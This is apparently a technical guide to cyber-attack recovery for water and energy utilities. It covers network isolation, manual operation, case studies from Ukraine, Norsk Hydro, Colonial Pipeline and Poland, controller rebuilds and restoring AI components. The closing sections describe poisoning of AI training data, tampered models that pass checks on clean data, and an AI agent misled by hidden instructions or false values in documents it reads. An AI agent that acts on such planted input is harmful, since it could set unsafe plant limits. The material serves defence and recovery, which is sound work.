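| Shared storage | Staff cannot reach programs, drawings or backups | Copies inside the OT network and offline |
| Licences | Engineering software refuses to start | Licence stored on site |
| Cloud-hosted AI | Forecasts, advice or pump commands stop | Simple local rule, or a local copy of the model |

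ASD's list of shared services covers the first four. ASD also tells operators to map cloud connections but does not mention software licences or AI models, so the owner has to add those.

Some of these failures take weeks to appear. If one computer's clock gains two seconds a day after the plant is disconnected and another's loses two, they will differ by five minutes after 75 days. That is enough for a widely used login system to refuse connections under its default settings, and a weekend test would miss the problem. Staff can look for such failures by deliberately setting the clocks on test equipment wrong and by checking when stored passwords, certificates and licences expire.

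A cloud-hosted AI controller can cause trouble much sooner. If it has turned the pumps off for the afternoon and the PLC keeps following the last command it received, cutting the connection leaves the pumps off indefinitely, and the reservoir drains as it would in an attack. The PLC should return to its own level rule if it receives no valid command for, say, ten minutes.

Other utilities may also depend on the plant's data. ASD therefore wants operators to work through the effects of isolation with their peers, and with the organisations that schedule supply, before they need to cut the links.

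### Cutting the connections in stages

ASD illustrates a graduated plan with a fictitious electricity transmission company. The table gives its five stages and adds the likely cost of each.

| Stage | What the company cuts | What it probably gives up |
|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Remote workers' access to OT | Repairs from home |
| 2 | Remote access to OT from within its own premises | Repairs from an office desk |
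| 3 | All connections between OT and other systems | Automatic data for planning, maintenance and billing |
| 4 | Lower-priority connections to other companies' OT | Some data from neighbouring grids |
| 5 | All remaining connections | Live data exchange with the operator that balances the wider grid |

The company may never need the fifth stage, but ASD insists that the company be able to reach it. A plan that ends at the third stage would not help if the attack came through a neighbouring grid.

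*Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance that the NCSC and its partners published in January 2026, describes three isolation strategies that depend on how the owner has built the network. At a site with few internal divisions, the only option is to cut all outside connections. At a better-divided site, staff can cut one service, for example by revoking a compromised vendor's access while other vendors stay connected. The third strategy uses data diodes, hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, so the site can keep sending measurements out while staff cut everything else.

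A diode may be valuable where losing the data would be dangerous or have national consequences. But ASD warns that a badly deployed one can disrupt operations, for instance by blocking the replies that some equipment needs before it will send data.

### When to cut

Isolating the plant early limits how far an intruder can spread, but it interrupts the business and cuts off outside support, possibly for a false alarm. If staff wait, the damage may already be done. For example, if an intruder needs four hours to get from the office network to the PLCs, and staff need five hours to confirm an infection in the office, staff who wait for confirmation will cut the link an hour after the intruder reaches the PLCs.

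A simple comparison shows how sure staff need to be. Let q be the chance that the suspected attack is real, H the harm prevented by cutting now rather than waiting for proof, and C the cost of cutting for nothing. If the attack is real, staff will have to cut the connection anyway, so C matters only when it is not. Cutting now is the better choice if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

Suppose H is $0.5 million. Blocking remote workers for a day might cost $1,000, so it is worthwhile if the chance of a real attack exceeds 0.2 per cent. Disconnecting the office might cost $20,000, which would require a chance of about 4 per cent. Complete isolation at $200,000 would require 29 per cent. The calculation assumes that each cut prevents the same harm, which overstates the value of blocking remote workers because it may do nothing about an intruder already inside. It still supports making the cheap cuts on weak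 evidence and the expensive ones only on stronger evidence.

Operators will not estimate q accurately in the middle of the night, so ASD's recommendation to define the triggers in advance is useful. Each trigger should be an event that an operator can recognise. At the waterworks, an unexplained login from a vendor's account could trigger the first stage, malicious software on an office computer could trigger the third, and a PLC program that differs from its known-good copy could trigger the fifth. A government warning can also be a trigger. After attacks on Polish energy infrastructure, the NCSC urged British operators to plan for severe threats, according to Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*.

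The plan should name who may order each cut, including at night, and how staff will carry it out. A utility with ten stations, each a 40-minute drive from the last, would need more than three hours to unplug them all with two crews. To meet the waterworks' one-hour limit, it would need a central point where staff can disconnect every station at once. As the NCSC points out, vendor contracts also need to provide for site visits when remote support stops.

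### Checking that the cut holds

A forgotten modem or a contractor's laptop can reconnect the networks without anyone noticing. ASD recommends three kinds of check throughout the isolation period. Staff inspect the tables that network devices use to direct traffic for routes between the OT and other networks, monitor the traffic, and regularly test whether they can connect to the OT from outside or to the outside from the OT. An alarm sounds if either connection succeeds.

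ASD recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems at the same time. Suppose stations A and B each use the other's login server as a backup. If staff isolate A on Monday and B on Tuesday, both tests may succeed while an office server handles part of the work unnoticed. Only a test that cuts off both stations and the office at once would expose these dependencies.

Operators should keep a paper copy of the isolation plan. Digital Watch's *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery* reports similar advice from the NCSC, which also wants firms to plan other ways for staff to communicate.

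Isolation creates risks of its own. ASD lists three:

- The isolated systems miss security patches.
- Outsiders, such as a security company that normally monitors the network, can see less of what is happening.
- Staff carry data in and out on removable media, such as USB sticks, which may be infected. The machine that scans them may also miss its updates.

These risks grow with time and peak when the plant reconnects, because a controller that has missed three months of patches is exposed again. Staff should update and check the systems before restoring any links, then restore the links in stages. They can reduce the risk from USB sticks by reserving a few for this purpose and by writing down short items, such as the next day's pumping schedule, instead of copying files.

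### Running by hand

An isolated plant can still run automatically if its PLCs are sound. The PLCs can keep controlling the pumps, and SCADA can work inside the isolated network. Staff must run the plant by hand when they cannot trust the controllers or are still rebuilding them.

At the waterworks, pumps operated by hand can deliver 0.5 megalitres an hour, half of what the town uses. If the reservoir is full and someone restarts the pumps by hand as soon as the attack stops them, the time before the water falls to the firefighting reserve doubles from nine hours to (12 − 3) / (1 − 0.5) = 18 hours. However, the plan allows two hours for detection and one for isolation, and the reservoir loses 3 megalitres in that time.

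| Hand pumping (megalitres an hour) | Starts after (hours) | Reserve reached after (hours) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 15 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 27 |

Fifteen hours is enough for the 14-hour recovery in which the first restoration fails, but not for a long isolation. If each pump delivers 0.25 megalitres an hour, adding hand controls to a third pump would leave 3.75 megalitres in the reservoir after a day. The utility plans to ask residents at that point to cut their use to 0.75 megalitres an hour. If they do, demand will match the three pumps' output and the level will stop falling.

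The crew also needs written instructions, because operating the plant by hand can cause damage too. If the operator starts two pumps and leaves the inlet to the small pump-house tank fully open, the tank receives twice as much water as the pumps remove and reaches its limit in about 100 seconds. The float switch should close the inlet before then, but the pumps will empty the tank within minutes unless someone reopens the inlet. The instructions should tell the operator to halve the inflow first. They should also give the normal readings, the limits at which to stop, and how to measure the water level and disinfectant without the usual sensors.

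Staff numbers limit how long a utility can run by hand. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or four people working 42 hours each, with nobody ill or on leave. If safety rules require two people in the pump house, staffing it takes eight of the utility's 12 operators, leaving four for the treatment works and everything else. They could manage for a few days with overtime. A utility with ten stations would need 40 people to staff one post at each. Few utilities could run by hand for the three months in Australia's planning goal, so most need clean PLCs working inside the isolated network well before then.

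### What it took in three attacks

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. ICS-CERT's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), a US government alert, says the attacks began within 30 minutes of each other. At one company, Kyivoblenergo, the attackers disconnected 30 substations for three hours, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016).

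The companies restored power within hours by switching to manual operation. Insurance Journal (2016) reports that this essentially meant disconnecting the infected workstations and servers from the grid. The attackers had tried to delay them by wiping computers, disabling communication devices at substations and scheduling shutdowns of backup power supplies. At one company, they also flooded the call centre so customers could not report outages. ASD's guide now advises that staff should not be able to control backup power from non-critical networks, which would help prevent a repeat.

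Two months later, all three companies were still running under what ICS-CERT called "constrained operations". Customers had electricity again, but the companies had not regained their normal ability to control the grid or, presumably, to handle another fault. ICS-CERT based its account on interviews with staff at six organisations and could not independently examine the technical evidence. SANS and E-ISAC, however, also drew on malware samples and other technical data.

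A cyber attack on 19 March 2019 affected the whole global organisation of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. According to the company's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019), a week later its energy and bauxite businesses were running normally, and its metal and rolled-products businesses were producing at normal rates with more manual work. In its extrusion business, which shapes aluminium into parts, production had reached 70 to 80 per cent in three of the four units. The fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill.

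Two days later, four of the five businesses were running at normal speed with manual workarounds, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28* (2019). The company's *2019*, a later summary of the attack, describes those workarounds as labour-intensive. Staff checked every computer in the company and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

The units differed enough that a single company-wide estimate of how well manual operation will work could mislead. They probably differed because a smelter makes much the same product all day, while a maker of building parts needs the details of each order, which it keeps on office computers. Norsk Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300–350 million kroner and later estimated 650–750 million for the year, so nearly half the loss came in that week. An owner deciding where to spend on recovery should therefore look closely at the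 first few days.

Colonial Pipeline began a precautionary shutdown about an hour after it discovered ransomware on 7 May 2021, according to Argus Media's *Colonial Pipeline acted quickly after hack*. The shutdown was fast, but it was not isolation in ASD's sense because the service also stopped.

Blount, Colonial's chief executive, wrote in his testimony to Congress that the company returned some local lines to manual operation within hours and all lines to service within days. The full shutdown lasted from Friday to Wednesday. At a Senate hearing a month after the attack, recorded in *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022), he said the company had spent the first week restoring the IT systems it needed to restart the pipeline safely. The restart therefore depended on IT systems, the kind of hidden dependency that a map of connections should reveal. Colonial was still restoring seven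 finance systems in the week of the hearing.

The company also had to make sure nobody had physically attacked the pipeline. In *Lankford Questions Colonial Pipeline CEO Following Ransomware Cyber Attack*, a transcript from Senator James Lankford's office, Blount says staff drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the 5,500-mile system. A recovery plan that allows time only for repairing computers would leave out these inspections.

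Nobody knows if the ransomware would have reached the OT, so it is hard to judge whether the shutdown was necessary. With separate equipment and local copies of the systems it needed, Colonial could have cut the link to its office network and kept at least some fuel moving while it investigated.

### Loss of manual skill

Colonial's executives decided that paying the ransom and restarting the computerised controls would be faster than running the whole pipeline by hand, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*. Blount, the CEO, told senators that many of the older workers who knew how to operate it manually had been retiring.

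This is one executive's account of one company, and it is more about retirement than automation. It does not show that anyone who stayed had become less skilled. No published study appears to have measured whether AI advice weakens plant operators' ability to work by hand, so claims either way are mostly inferred from other kinds of automation.

The skill could plausibly disappear in two ways. The first is the one Blount described. If eight of the waterworks' 12 operators can run the pumps by hand, and one of them retires each year without training a successor, only three remain after five years, too few to staff even one post around the clock. Automation makes this loss easy to overlook because the pumps run well without manual control.

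The second is that the remaining operators lack practice. An AI adviser may affect different skills from an automatic controller, because it leaves the physical work to the operators but does more of the diagnosis. They may still know how to close a valve but be slower to work out which one to close. Training that covers only how to operate the switches would not address this.

A utility can collect its own evidence cheaply. Before installing an adviser, it can time operators as they diagnose simulated faults from raw readings, then repeat the test a year later with similar faults and the adviser turned off. With 12 operators the result would be rough, and some would improve just from having taken the test before. A sharp slowdown would still matter, because operators lose a cloud-hosted adviser as soon as staff cut the connection, which is when they have the most to diagnose.

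## Rebuilding the control system

If staff at the example waterworks run two pumps by hand from hour 3, the town will start to draw on the firefighting reserve at hour 15. By then, the staff must replace the controller, which an intruder may have altered, with one they can trust. CI Fortify makes a complete rebuild one of its two goals but leaves the procedure to each operator.

Much of the public evidence on such rebuilds comes from Poland, where attackers damaged control equipment at a heat and power plant and about 30 wind and solar farms on one winter day. Staff at the plant began restoring controllers while the attacker was still connected.

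### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks came during frost and snowstorms, just before New Year's Eve. The attackers demanded no ransom and aimed only to destroy. CERT Polska, a national team that handles computer security incidents, investigated the attacks. Its *Energy Sector Incident Report* covers the wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant with nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturer. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* covers a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people.

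At each wind or solar farm, the attackers reached the substation that connects the farm to the grid. These substations normally have no staff, and the grid company monitors and controls them through a remote terminal unit (RTU), a controller that relays measurements and instructions. The attackers corrupted the RTUs' software, so that some RTUs restarted endlessly and others lost their files. In two cases they also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults.

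The farms kept generating, but the grid companies could no longer communicate with them or control them remotely. Curves plotted for that day would therefore show a large drop in the number of sites under remote control but none in electricity delivered. CERT Polska judges that the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the national grid.

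Nobody appears to have published how long the owners took to replace the ruined units. A manager at Dragos, a security company that worked on the response, told SecurityWeek that a repair process now existed but that some devices were too badly damaged to restore in the field. Those sites needed a new unit or a workshop repair.

At the smaller heat and power plant, the attacker became active in the network at about 5:30 in the morning and stopped several controllers, setting passwords that prevented staff from restarting or reprogramming them. A steam turbine shut down, as did the system that treats water for the plant's own use. Staff began the recovery at about 7:30, resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading backups of the control programs. CERT Polska describes the outage as short but does not give its length. It reports that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.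 Heat stored in the pipes and buildings may have helped keep customers warm.

The attacker stayed until about 10:10, two hours and 40 minutes after the recovery began. The attacker's last known step inside the plant was to damage the controller used to get in, and a factory reset could not revive it. In the published account, it was the attacker who closed the route into the plant. CERT Polska reports no second stoppage, but the attacker could have attempted one while still inside.

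Contractors were doing maintenance that day, and the plant assumed that one of them had made a mistake, so staff had no reason to look for an intruder. The plant reported the event for information only. CERT Polska knew about the other attacks and investigated anyway. It took more than three months to trace the intruder's route, which ran from a wind farm through a grid company's private mobile network.

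The attackers also tried to slow the repair. At the smaller plant, they gave ten switches and other communication devices new passwords and unreachable network addresses. The timing suggests that a program made the changes. If a technician needs half an hour to recover each device by hand, ten devices take five hours. The attackers did the same to communication devices at the wind and solar farms, where they also wiped the firewall settings.

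The government statement *Poland stops cyberattacks on energy infrastructure* (gov.pl, January 2026) reported "no blackout or other negative consequences". Customers were unaffected, but the attack left engineers with ruined remote terminal units (RTUs).

### The order of work

A rebuild has seven steps: shut the attacker out, secure the evidence, restore the network and its accounts, reload the controllers, replace those that won't reload, test the system against the physical process, and reconnect it. *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026), a draft NIST guide, works through most of these steps in a laboratory with a conveyor, a robot and three simulated attacks.

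**Shutting the attacker out** comes first because an intruder who is still connected can undo every later step. It is hard to prove that the attacker is gone. In one laboratory scenario, the team relied on three signs: network traffic looked normal, nobody had logged in unexpectedly, and software had been altered on only one operator screen. Such signs mean little unless staff recorded normal traffic before the attack.

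A few days of monitoring can miss an intruder. At the Polish manufacturer, the attackers had scheduled weekly tasks on a network device to keep their access even if staff changed the passwords. A team that watched the network for three days would have had only a 43 per cent chance (3/7) of seeing such a task run. Cutting the connection is more dependable than monitoring, because an intruder cannot use a stolen password without a way in. ASD lists faster eviction and safe rebuilding among the benefits of isolation. Malicious software already inside can still act on a timer, so staff have to rebuild every device that might contain it.

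Staff have to collect evidence before any reset, because a reset can erase it. They copy the logs and the program from each suspect device, photograph its indicator lights and wiring, and label whatever they remove.

**Network equipment and accounts** come next because engineers need a clean laptop and a working connection to load a PLC. The accounts also have to be new. At the large Polish plant, the attackers had copied the database of network accounts, so restoring the login server from a backup would also have restored the stolen passwords. After a simulated data theft, Powell and colleagues created a new account for the affected employee and rebuilt the database on a new virtual machine with a new password.

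The large plant had much less to rebuild than it might have because its security software stopped the attackers' data-destroying program on more than 100 computers where it had already started. This is an example of robustness in the sense of absorbing an attack.

Staff can now load each controller's firmware, program and settings. Before loading a file, they compare its hash, a short code calculated from the contents, with the one they recorded when they made the backup. Any change to the file changes the hash. For older equipment that does not support this check, NIST suggests comparing the program running in the controller with the offline copy.

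**Ruined hardware** shows up at this stage, when a device will not start or rejects its files. If staff already know that a device is dead, they should fit the spare earlier, while a colleague prepares the laptop.

**Testing** starts with the safety system. The guide OT Security Notes (2026) treats this as mandatory before a restart, whatever the pressure to resume production. Staff then test individual functions, the links between systems, and security. At the waterworks, they lift the float switch and check that the inlet valve closes. They compare the PLC's level reading with a dipstick measurement, run each pump in manual mode and measure the flow, and only then let the PLC take control.

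**Reconnection** comes last because the pumps can run without outside links, and an attacker could use those links to return. Powell and colleagues restarted their simulated production line while it was still cut off from the company network, then reconnected it after specialists had wiped and reinstalled the affected workstations.

### What has to be ready

Most of this work is impossible without preparation. The table draws largely on NIST's list of what operators should keep, with likely consequences added.

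| Keep ready | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Offline copies of firmware, programs, settings and screen graphics | Engineers have to write the program again from memory |
| Spare devices that accept those copies | A good backup has nothing to run on |
| Passwords, licences, cables and programming software | Staff cannot open or load the backup |
| Wiring diagrams and lists of inputs and outputs, on paper | Staff have to trace each wire by hand |
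| A written description of how the plant should respond to each condition | Nobody can tell whether a test has passed |
| At least two people who have done the job before | One absence stops the rebuild |

Wiring records are easy to neglect. If a PLC has 24 unlabelled wires and a technician needs two minutes to trace each, replacing it takes an extra 48 minutes, and the waterworks' nine-hour plan has only 30 minutes to spare. A mistake could also connect one pump's start command to another pump.

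NIST recommends keeping backups on site and off site, and protecting them with measures such as encryption or media that nobody can overwrite. Encrypted backups are useless if the only key was on the server that the attackers wiped, so the waterworks keeps a printed copy of the key in the safe. The Australian Signals Directorate also advises operators to decide in advance where to place spares so that staff can reach them quickly. For a utility with ten stations, one central store may be cheaper, but staff then have to drive there before every repair.

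### Speed, evidence and eviction

The factory resets at the smaller Polish plant shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover them. Resetting the controllers was still reasonable because it was winter, 50,000 people depended on the plant for heat, and staff thought they were correcting a contractor's mistake.

But some of the harm fell on other plants. CERT Polska found that the weakness in the mobile network was common in Poland, and it believes similar configurations are widespread abroad. Other plants stayed exposed while investigators worked without the logs. A plant that considers only its own losses will therefore preserve too little evidence.

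NERC, the North American grid regulator, favours speed. Its standard *Cyber Security — Recovery Plans for BES Cyber Systems*, which its board adopted in 2024, requires a process for preserving data about the cause of an incident, with the caveat that this "should not impede or restrict recovery". That is sensible when homes have no power, but it treats evidence as separate from recovery. To rebuild properly, staff need to know at least which backups are safe to load and whether the way in is still open. They can use logs to check the second and to find out when the intruder arrived, which determines the first.

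At the waterworks, copying everything from the suspect PLC takes 40 minutes, which extends the recovery from 8 hours 30 minutes to 9 hours 10 minutes. If nobody pumps by hand, the reservoir falls to 2.8 megalitres in that time, just below the reserve. The staff can avoid the delay by taking five minutes to export the logs, fitting the spare PLC, and keeping the old one for investigators. They can also have the PLC send its logs to another computer every day, so that a reset erases only one copy. Pumping by hand from hour 3 gives them six more hours, enough to do both the copying and the recovery properly. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* calls the ability to return to manual control vital immediately after an incident.

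Preserving evidence can also take away a tool that engineers need for the rebuild. In one of the laboratory scenarios, investigators kept the only laptop with the controller's programming software. The engineer had to work with the manufacturer to move the licence to a new machine, which might be impossible at an isolated plant. Having a second licensed laptop would solve the problem.

Restoring and checking the waterworks' equipment takes 5.5 hours, and searching for the intruder takes two. If the search always succeeded, doing it before rebuilding would save time on average only if the intruder had more than a 36 per cent chance (2 / 5.5) of undoing the first rebuild. Isolation should bring that chance far below 36 per cent, so the staff should cut the links, then rebuild and search at the same time. Without isolation, the chance could easily be above 36 per cent. No second stoppage was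 reported at the Polish plant even though the intruder was still there, but one fortunate case is weak support for copying its approach.

All of this assumes that staff suspect an attack. In another of the laboratory scenarios, a conveyor repeatedly makes the wrong product while the factory is unstaffed, and management reprimands a blameless operator. Nobody treats the problem as an attack for several days. The scenario is invented, but the Polish plant similarly assumed that its contractors were at fault. Until staff find a technical cause for a stoppage, they should save the logs before resetting anything and disconnect remote access. They lose little by taking these steps, even if a contractor turns out to be responsible. CERT Polska also wants plants to report unexplained failures, because a national team can see that several have happened on the same morning.

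### Repair or replacement

Replacing a damaged device with a spare is usually faster than repairing it, and it leaves the original untouched as evidence. It also removes most doubts about whether the attacker has hidden something in the device in use.

A factory reset can leave part of a device's memory unchanged. At the Polish wind farm, the attacker reset a mobile router to erase the traces, but the router's older software kept a record of events through the reset, and investigators recovered it. Malicious changes might survive in the same way. Engineers who have to reuse a suspect device should reset its settings and also reload its firmware from a trusted copy, if the manufacturer provides a way to do so.

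A stock of spares sized for ordinary failures may be too small after an attack. If each of 30 RTUs has a 2 per cent chance of failing in a year, their owner can expect 0.6 failures annually, and two spares are plenty. But an attack can ruin all 30 in a morning. Borrowing from neighbouring companies may not help if the same attackers have hit them too.

Few owners will buy 30 spares, so most have to decide which devices the service cannot do without. If its protection relays work, a wind farm that keeps generating can wait longer for a new RTU than a pumping station can wait for a PLC. Owners should store spares for the urgent devices and arrange workshop repairs for the rest.

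### One site at a time or all together

Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* points out that small energy sites often share standard configurations, which lets attackers repeat what worked at the first site. Standardisation also helps repair crews, because a procedure that restores one RTU will probably restore others of the same model.

Restarting each site as soon as it is rebuilt restores some service early, but the site may be reinfected by one still waiting to be rebuilt. Restarting all sites together avoids this but lengthens the outage. A utility with ten stations might have two crews working in shifts, each rebuilding five stations at six hours per station, including travel and tests. The first stations would be ready after six hours and the last after 30. The utility would lose 180 station-hours of service if each station restarted as soon as it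 was ready, and 300 if they all waited for the last.

Isolation again allows a compromise, in which the crews disconnect every station at the start, rebuild each one, and let it run alone. The utility reconnects the stations only when all ten are clean and the crews have fixed the original weakness everywhere. The utility loses only 180 station-hours, and no station can reinfect another. This approach works only if each station can manage its own water level, and it leaves the control room without remote control for at least 30 hours.

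### How rebuilds fail

Reinfection often looks like a repeat of the original fault, such as a setting changing back or a controller stopping again a few hours after staff restored it. The backup itself may be the cause. According to Industrial Cyber's *NCCoE project on manufacturing focuses on Respond and Recover elements*, the last known good state may contain the original vulnerability, someone may have tampered with the stored copy, or the copy may include malware that has not yet activated.

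The attack on the smaller Polish plant shows why the date of a backup matters. The attacker was exploring the plant's network from 18 December and connected to three controllers on 25 December, for reasons that CERT Polska could not establish. A backup made on 26 December might therefore have contained the attacker's changes, and one from 17 December would have been safer. Staff could not have known this at 7:30 on the morning of the attack. When in doubt, staff should load the oldest copy that still matches the equipment, then add later approved changes by hand.

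An attacker can cause a fault without changing the program. In the conveyor scenario, the intruder used a stolen account to choose a different product, which the program allowed. Reloading the program would not have prevented a repeat, so the team also disabled the account and added a password to the controller. If a fault returns after a reload, staff should look for how an attacker could have got in before loading the same files again.

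An outdated backup can pass every file check and still be wrong for the plant. At the waterworks, engineers replaced the reservoir's level sensor last spring. The old sensor's maximum signal meant 6 metres of water, and the new one's means 5. A control program backed up before the change would overstate every level by a fifth. It would read 12 megalitres when the reservoir held 10 and stop the pumps, leaving the town with seven hours of water above the reserve instead of nine. The file's hash would match because nobody had altered the file, but measuring the water with a dipstick would reveal the error in minutes. NERC requires grid operators to test a sample of their recovery data for compatibility with the current configuration, which should catch some errors of this kind.

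A backup that nobody has ever loaded is still a risk. It may be incomplete, need a password that only a former contractor knows, or require a firmware version that the spare does not have. If each of 20 vital devices has a backup with a 95 per cent chance of loading, and the failures are independent, the chance that all 20 load is only 36 per cent. NIST recommends regular test restorations on equipment that is not in service. The waterworks can do this with its spare PLC on a workbench, using a lamp in place of each pump and a dial in place of the level sensor.

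## Restoring the AI components

An engineer can read a PLC program line by line and see that it starts a pump when the reservoir falls below a set level. A learned model has no such lines to read, because its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a training program adjusted until the outputs fitted past data. If a restored model's hash matches the recorded one, staff know that the weights are the same as those saved, but not whether those weights were sound.

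At the example waterworks, this problem can wait until the pumps are running. The PLC controls the pumps without the demand forecaster, and the owner has allowed two weeks to restore the forecaster. A plant where a model controls the equipment has to address the problem much sooner.

### How much control AI has now

Few plants seem to be in that position, although nobody appears to have published a count. CISA and eight partners from seven countries describe typical uses of AI in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Predictive models mostly run near the process, where they spot anomalies or forecast maintenance, while language models mostly run on business networks. Some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads.

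*Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control loop, and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms and for mining. Lee runs the security company Dragos, whose *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) mentioned "some early deployments" of agents that make control decisions earlier in the year. Neither source names a plant, and Dragos sells monitoring for these systems, so they are better evidence that direct control by AI exists than of how common it is.

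In voluntary guidance, CISA and its partners call for every AI-enabled process to have a fail-safe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. They advise operators to set thresholds for switching to a non-AI system when the model's outputs become too poor or unsafe, and to limit active AI control without a person in the loop. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, and that incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace each AI system.

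The owner has to choose the thresholds and can derive them from the physical process. If the waterworks' forecasts are too low by an average of 0.15 megalitres an hour, the reservoir holds 3.6 megalitres less than planned after a day. This is 40 per cent of the water above the firefighting reserve. An owner who cannot accept that shortfall would need to switch the forecaster off at a smaller error.

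The guidance covers restoration in less detail. It tells operators to define a known good state so that they can judge when to restore from a backup, but gives no procedure for checking a restored model. It also recommends refining models continuously with new plant data. This keeps them accurate, but an intruder who can alter the data can also influence the next version.

### Altered model files

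If an intruder changes a model's file, its hash may no longer match the one on record, or the model may start producing senseless outputs. The waterworks can also keep 200 sets of past inputs with the approved model's forecasts for them. If the model in use gives different forecasts for the same inputs, its weights, software or settings have changed. Until staff have restored it, they can forecast demand using the average for the same hour and weekday over the past month.

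Operators should restore a digitally signed version of the model. An intruder who can replace both the model and the list of hashes can make a tampered model pass a hash check, but cannot forge a signature without the private key, which staff keep offline.

The backup has to include the settings used to scale the model's inputs, as well as the weights. Many models receive their inputs as fractions of a maximum. If the forecaster learned to divide the reservoir volume by 12, but staff restore an old settings file that divides by 10, a reservoir holding 6 megalitres looks 60 per cent full instead of 50. The model then works as if the town had another 1.2 megalitres. Running the 200 test cases would expose the mismatch.

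Those tests confirm that staff have restored the approved model, but they cannot show that nobody tampered with it before approval. In experiments with models used for control, *When the World Lies* (2026) found that three of four tampered models looked normal on every check that used clean data.

### Poisoned data

False live readings can mislead a sound model. Suppose an attacker corrupts the town's flow meter for a day, and the forecasting model uses the last seven days of demand. The forecasts can remain wrong for another week after the meter is repaired, because the false readings are still in the model's input. Restoring the model file would not remove them. Staff have to replace the false readings with estimates, or use the monthly averages until the week is over.

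False training data do lasting damage because the model learns from them, and the effect can be hard to see in an overall score. Suppose engineers test an anomaly detector on 1,000 cases, 20 of which are attacks on the pumps. If the detector starts to miss half of those attacks, its overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. *Robust Industrial Cyber Physical Classification Using Neuromorphic Temporal Embeddings* (2026) describes experiments by Paphitis and colleagues on a simulated power grid. Relabelling 10–20 per cent of one class of attack before a periodic retraining greatly weakened detection of that class but barely changed overall accuracy. Engineers should therefore test each type of attack separately, using cases they recorded and stored offline before the tampering.

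Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, contaminated the training data of 11 detectors with data from a water-treatment test plant. They either added attack records labelled as normal or added noise to normal records, contaminating 1 to 10 per cent of the training set. The mislabelled attack records did the most harm, especially to detectors that compare each reading with its nearest neighbours. Several simpler methods stayed fairly stable. A detector's score on clean data did not predict how well it would perform after contamination, so an owner cannot choose a robust one from the usual benchmark results. The experiment used clean data to set alarm thresholds, which a plant with a compromised archive might not have.

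While the detector is off, the waterworks can rely on fixed alarm limits for level, pressure and pump current, and on readings that staff take by hand.

### Why a clean backup may not be enough

Suppose an intruder begins altering stored flow readings on 10 March. Engineers retrain the detector on 1 April, then test and sign it. Staff discover the intrusion on 1 May. The April version passes the signature and hash checks, but it was trained on three weeks of false readings. Staff therefore need to restore the January version, which was trained before the tampering began.

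For each version, the owner should therefore record the last date of the training data as well as the date of the backup. Staff can then choose the newest version whose data end before the earliest plausible date of tampering. They need the logs to estimate when the tampering began, which is another reason to save the logs before resetting equipment. The older model may be less accurate. For example, if the utility connected a housing estate in February, a detector trained on data up to January may raise a false alarm every evening until engineers retrain it.

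Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson (2026) prove in *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* that no method can guarantee finding the false records in an archive from the dataset alone. A record of 6 megalitres when the reservoir held 5 could come from tampering, or from an untouched sensor that reads a fifth too high. If the attacker alters every record consistently, both explanations fit the data equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, staff need outside knowledge, such as a dipstick measurement or a copy that nobody could overwrite.

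Practical filters also have trouble detecting poisoned data. In one set of tests, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a screening program did little better than chance when the data was carefully disguised.

Removing most of the false records may not repair the model. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, manipulated 1 per cent of the training data for image classifiers. Even when they removed 80 per cent of the manipulated samples and retrained from scratch, the harm remained, although a training set of 50,000 images would then contain only 100 manipulated samples. Discarding everything from a suspect source after the suspected date is therefore safer than picking out individual records. The waterworks would lose seven weeks of flow data, which it can collect again.

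Shinohara and colleagues designed a controller that can keep operating in the meantime. It first uses only data from protected storage. Once it has collected enough varied live measurements, it uses them to reconstruct the unprotected part of the archive, then returns to full operation. They tested the design on a simulated inverted pendulum. The controller requires clean live measurements, and protected sensors that reveal enough about the state of the process. Until the reconstruction is complete, it cannot guarantee that quantities recorded only in unprotected storage will stay within their limits. At a plant, a separate safeguard, such as the tank's float switch, needs to enforce those limits.

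### An AI agent misled by its inputs

An AI agent can do harm even when its model file and training data are intact. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an instruction hidden in an email, a file or a tool's output may change what the agent does. The attacker may not need an instruction. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a defence for such agents, points out that an agent can follow the user's plan correctly and still pass on a value the attacker chose. At a waterworks, that value could be a false pressure limit in a maintenance record.

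Staff may notice a hidden instruction when the agent takes an action that nobody requested. A false value is harder to notice because every step looks normal, so staff have to compare the agent's settings with the known-good copy.

The fallback is to remove the agent's permission to change anything and let operators work from the raw alarms. Restoring the model would reload the same weights, so staff should instead clear the agent's saved memory, remove the false document, check the descriptions of its tools and issue new passwords. They also have to reverse the agent's changes to the plant. CISA recommends giving AI systems their own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. If an agent has adjusted six pumping stations since it read the false document, staff can use those logs to find all six.

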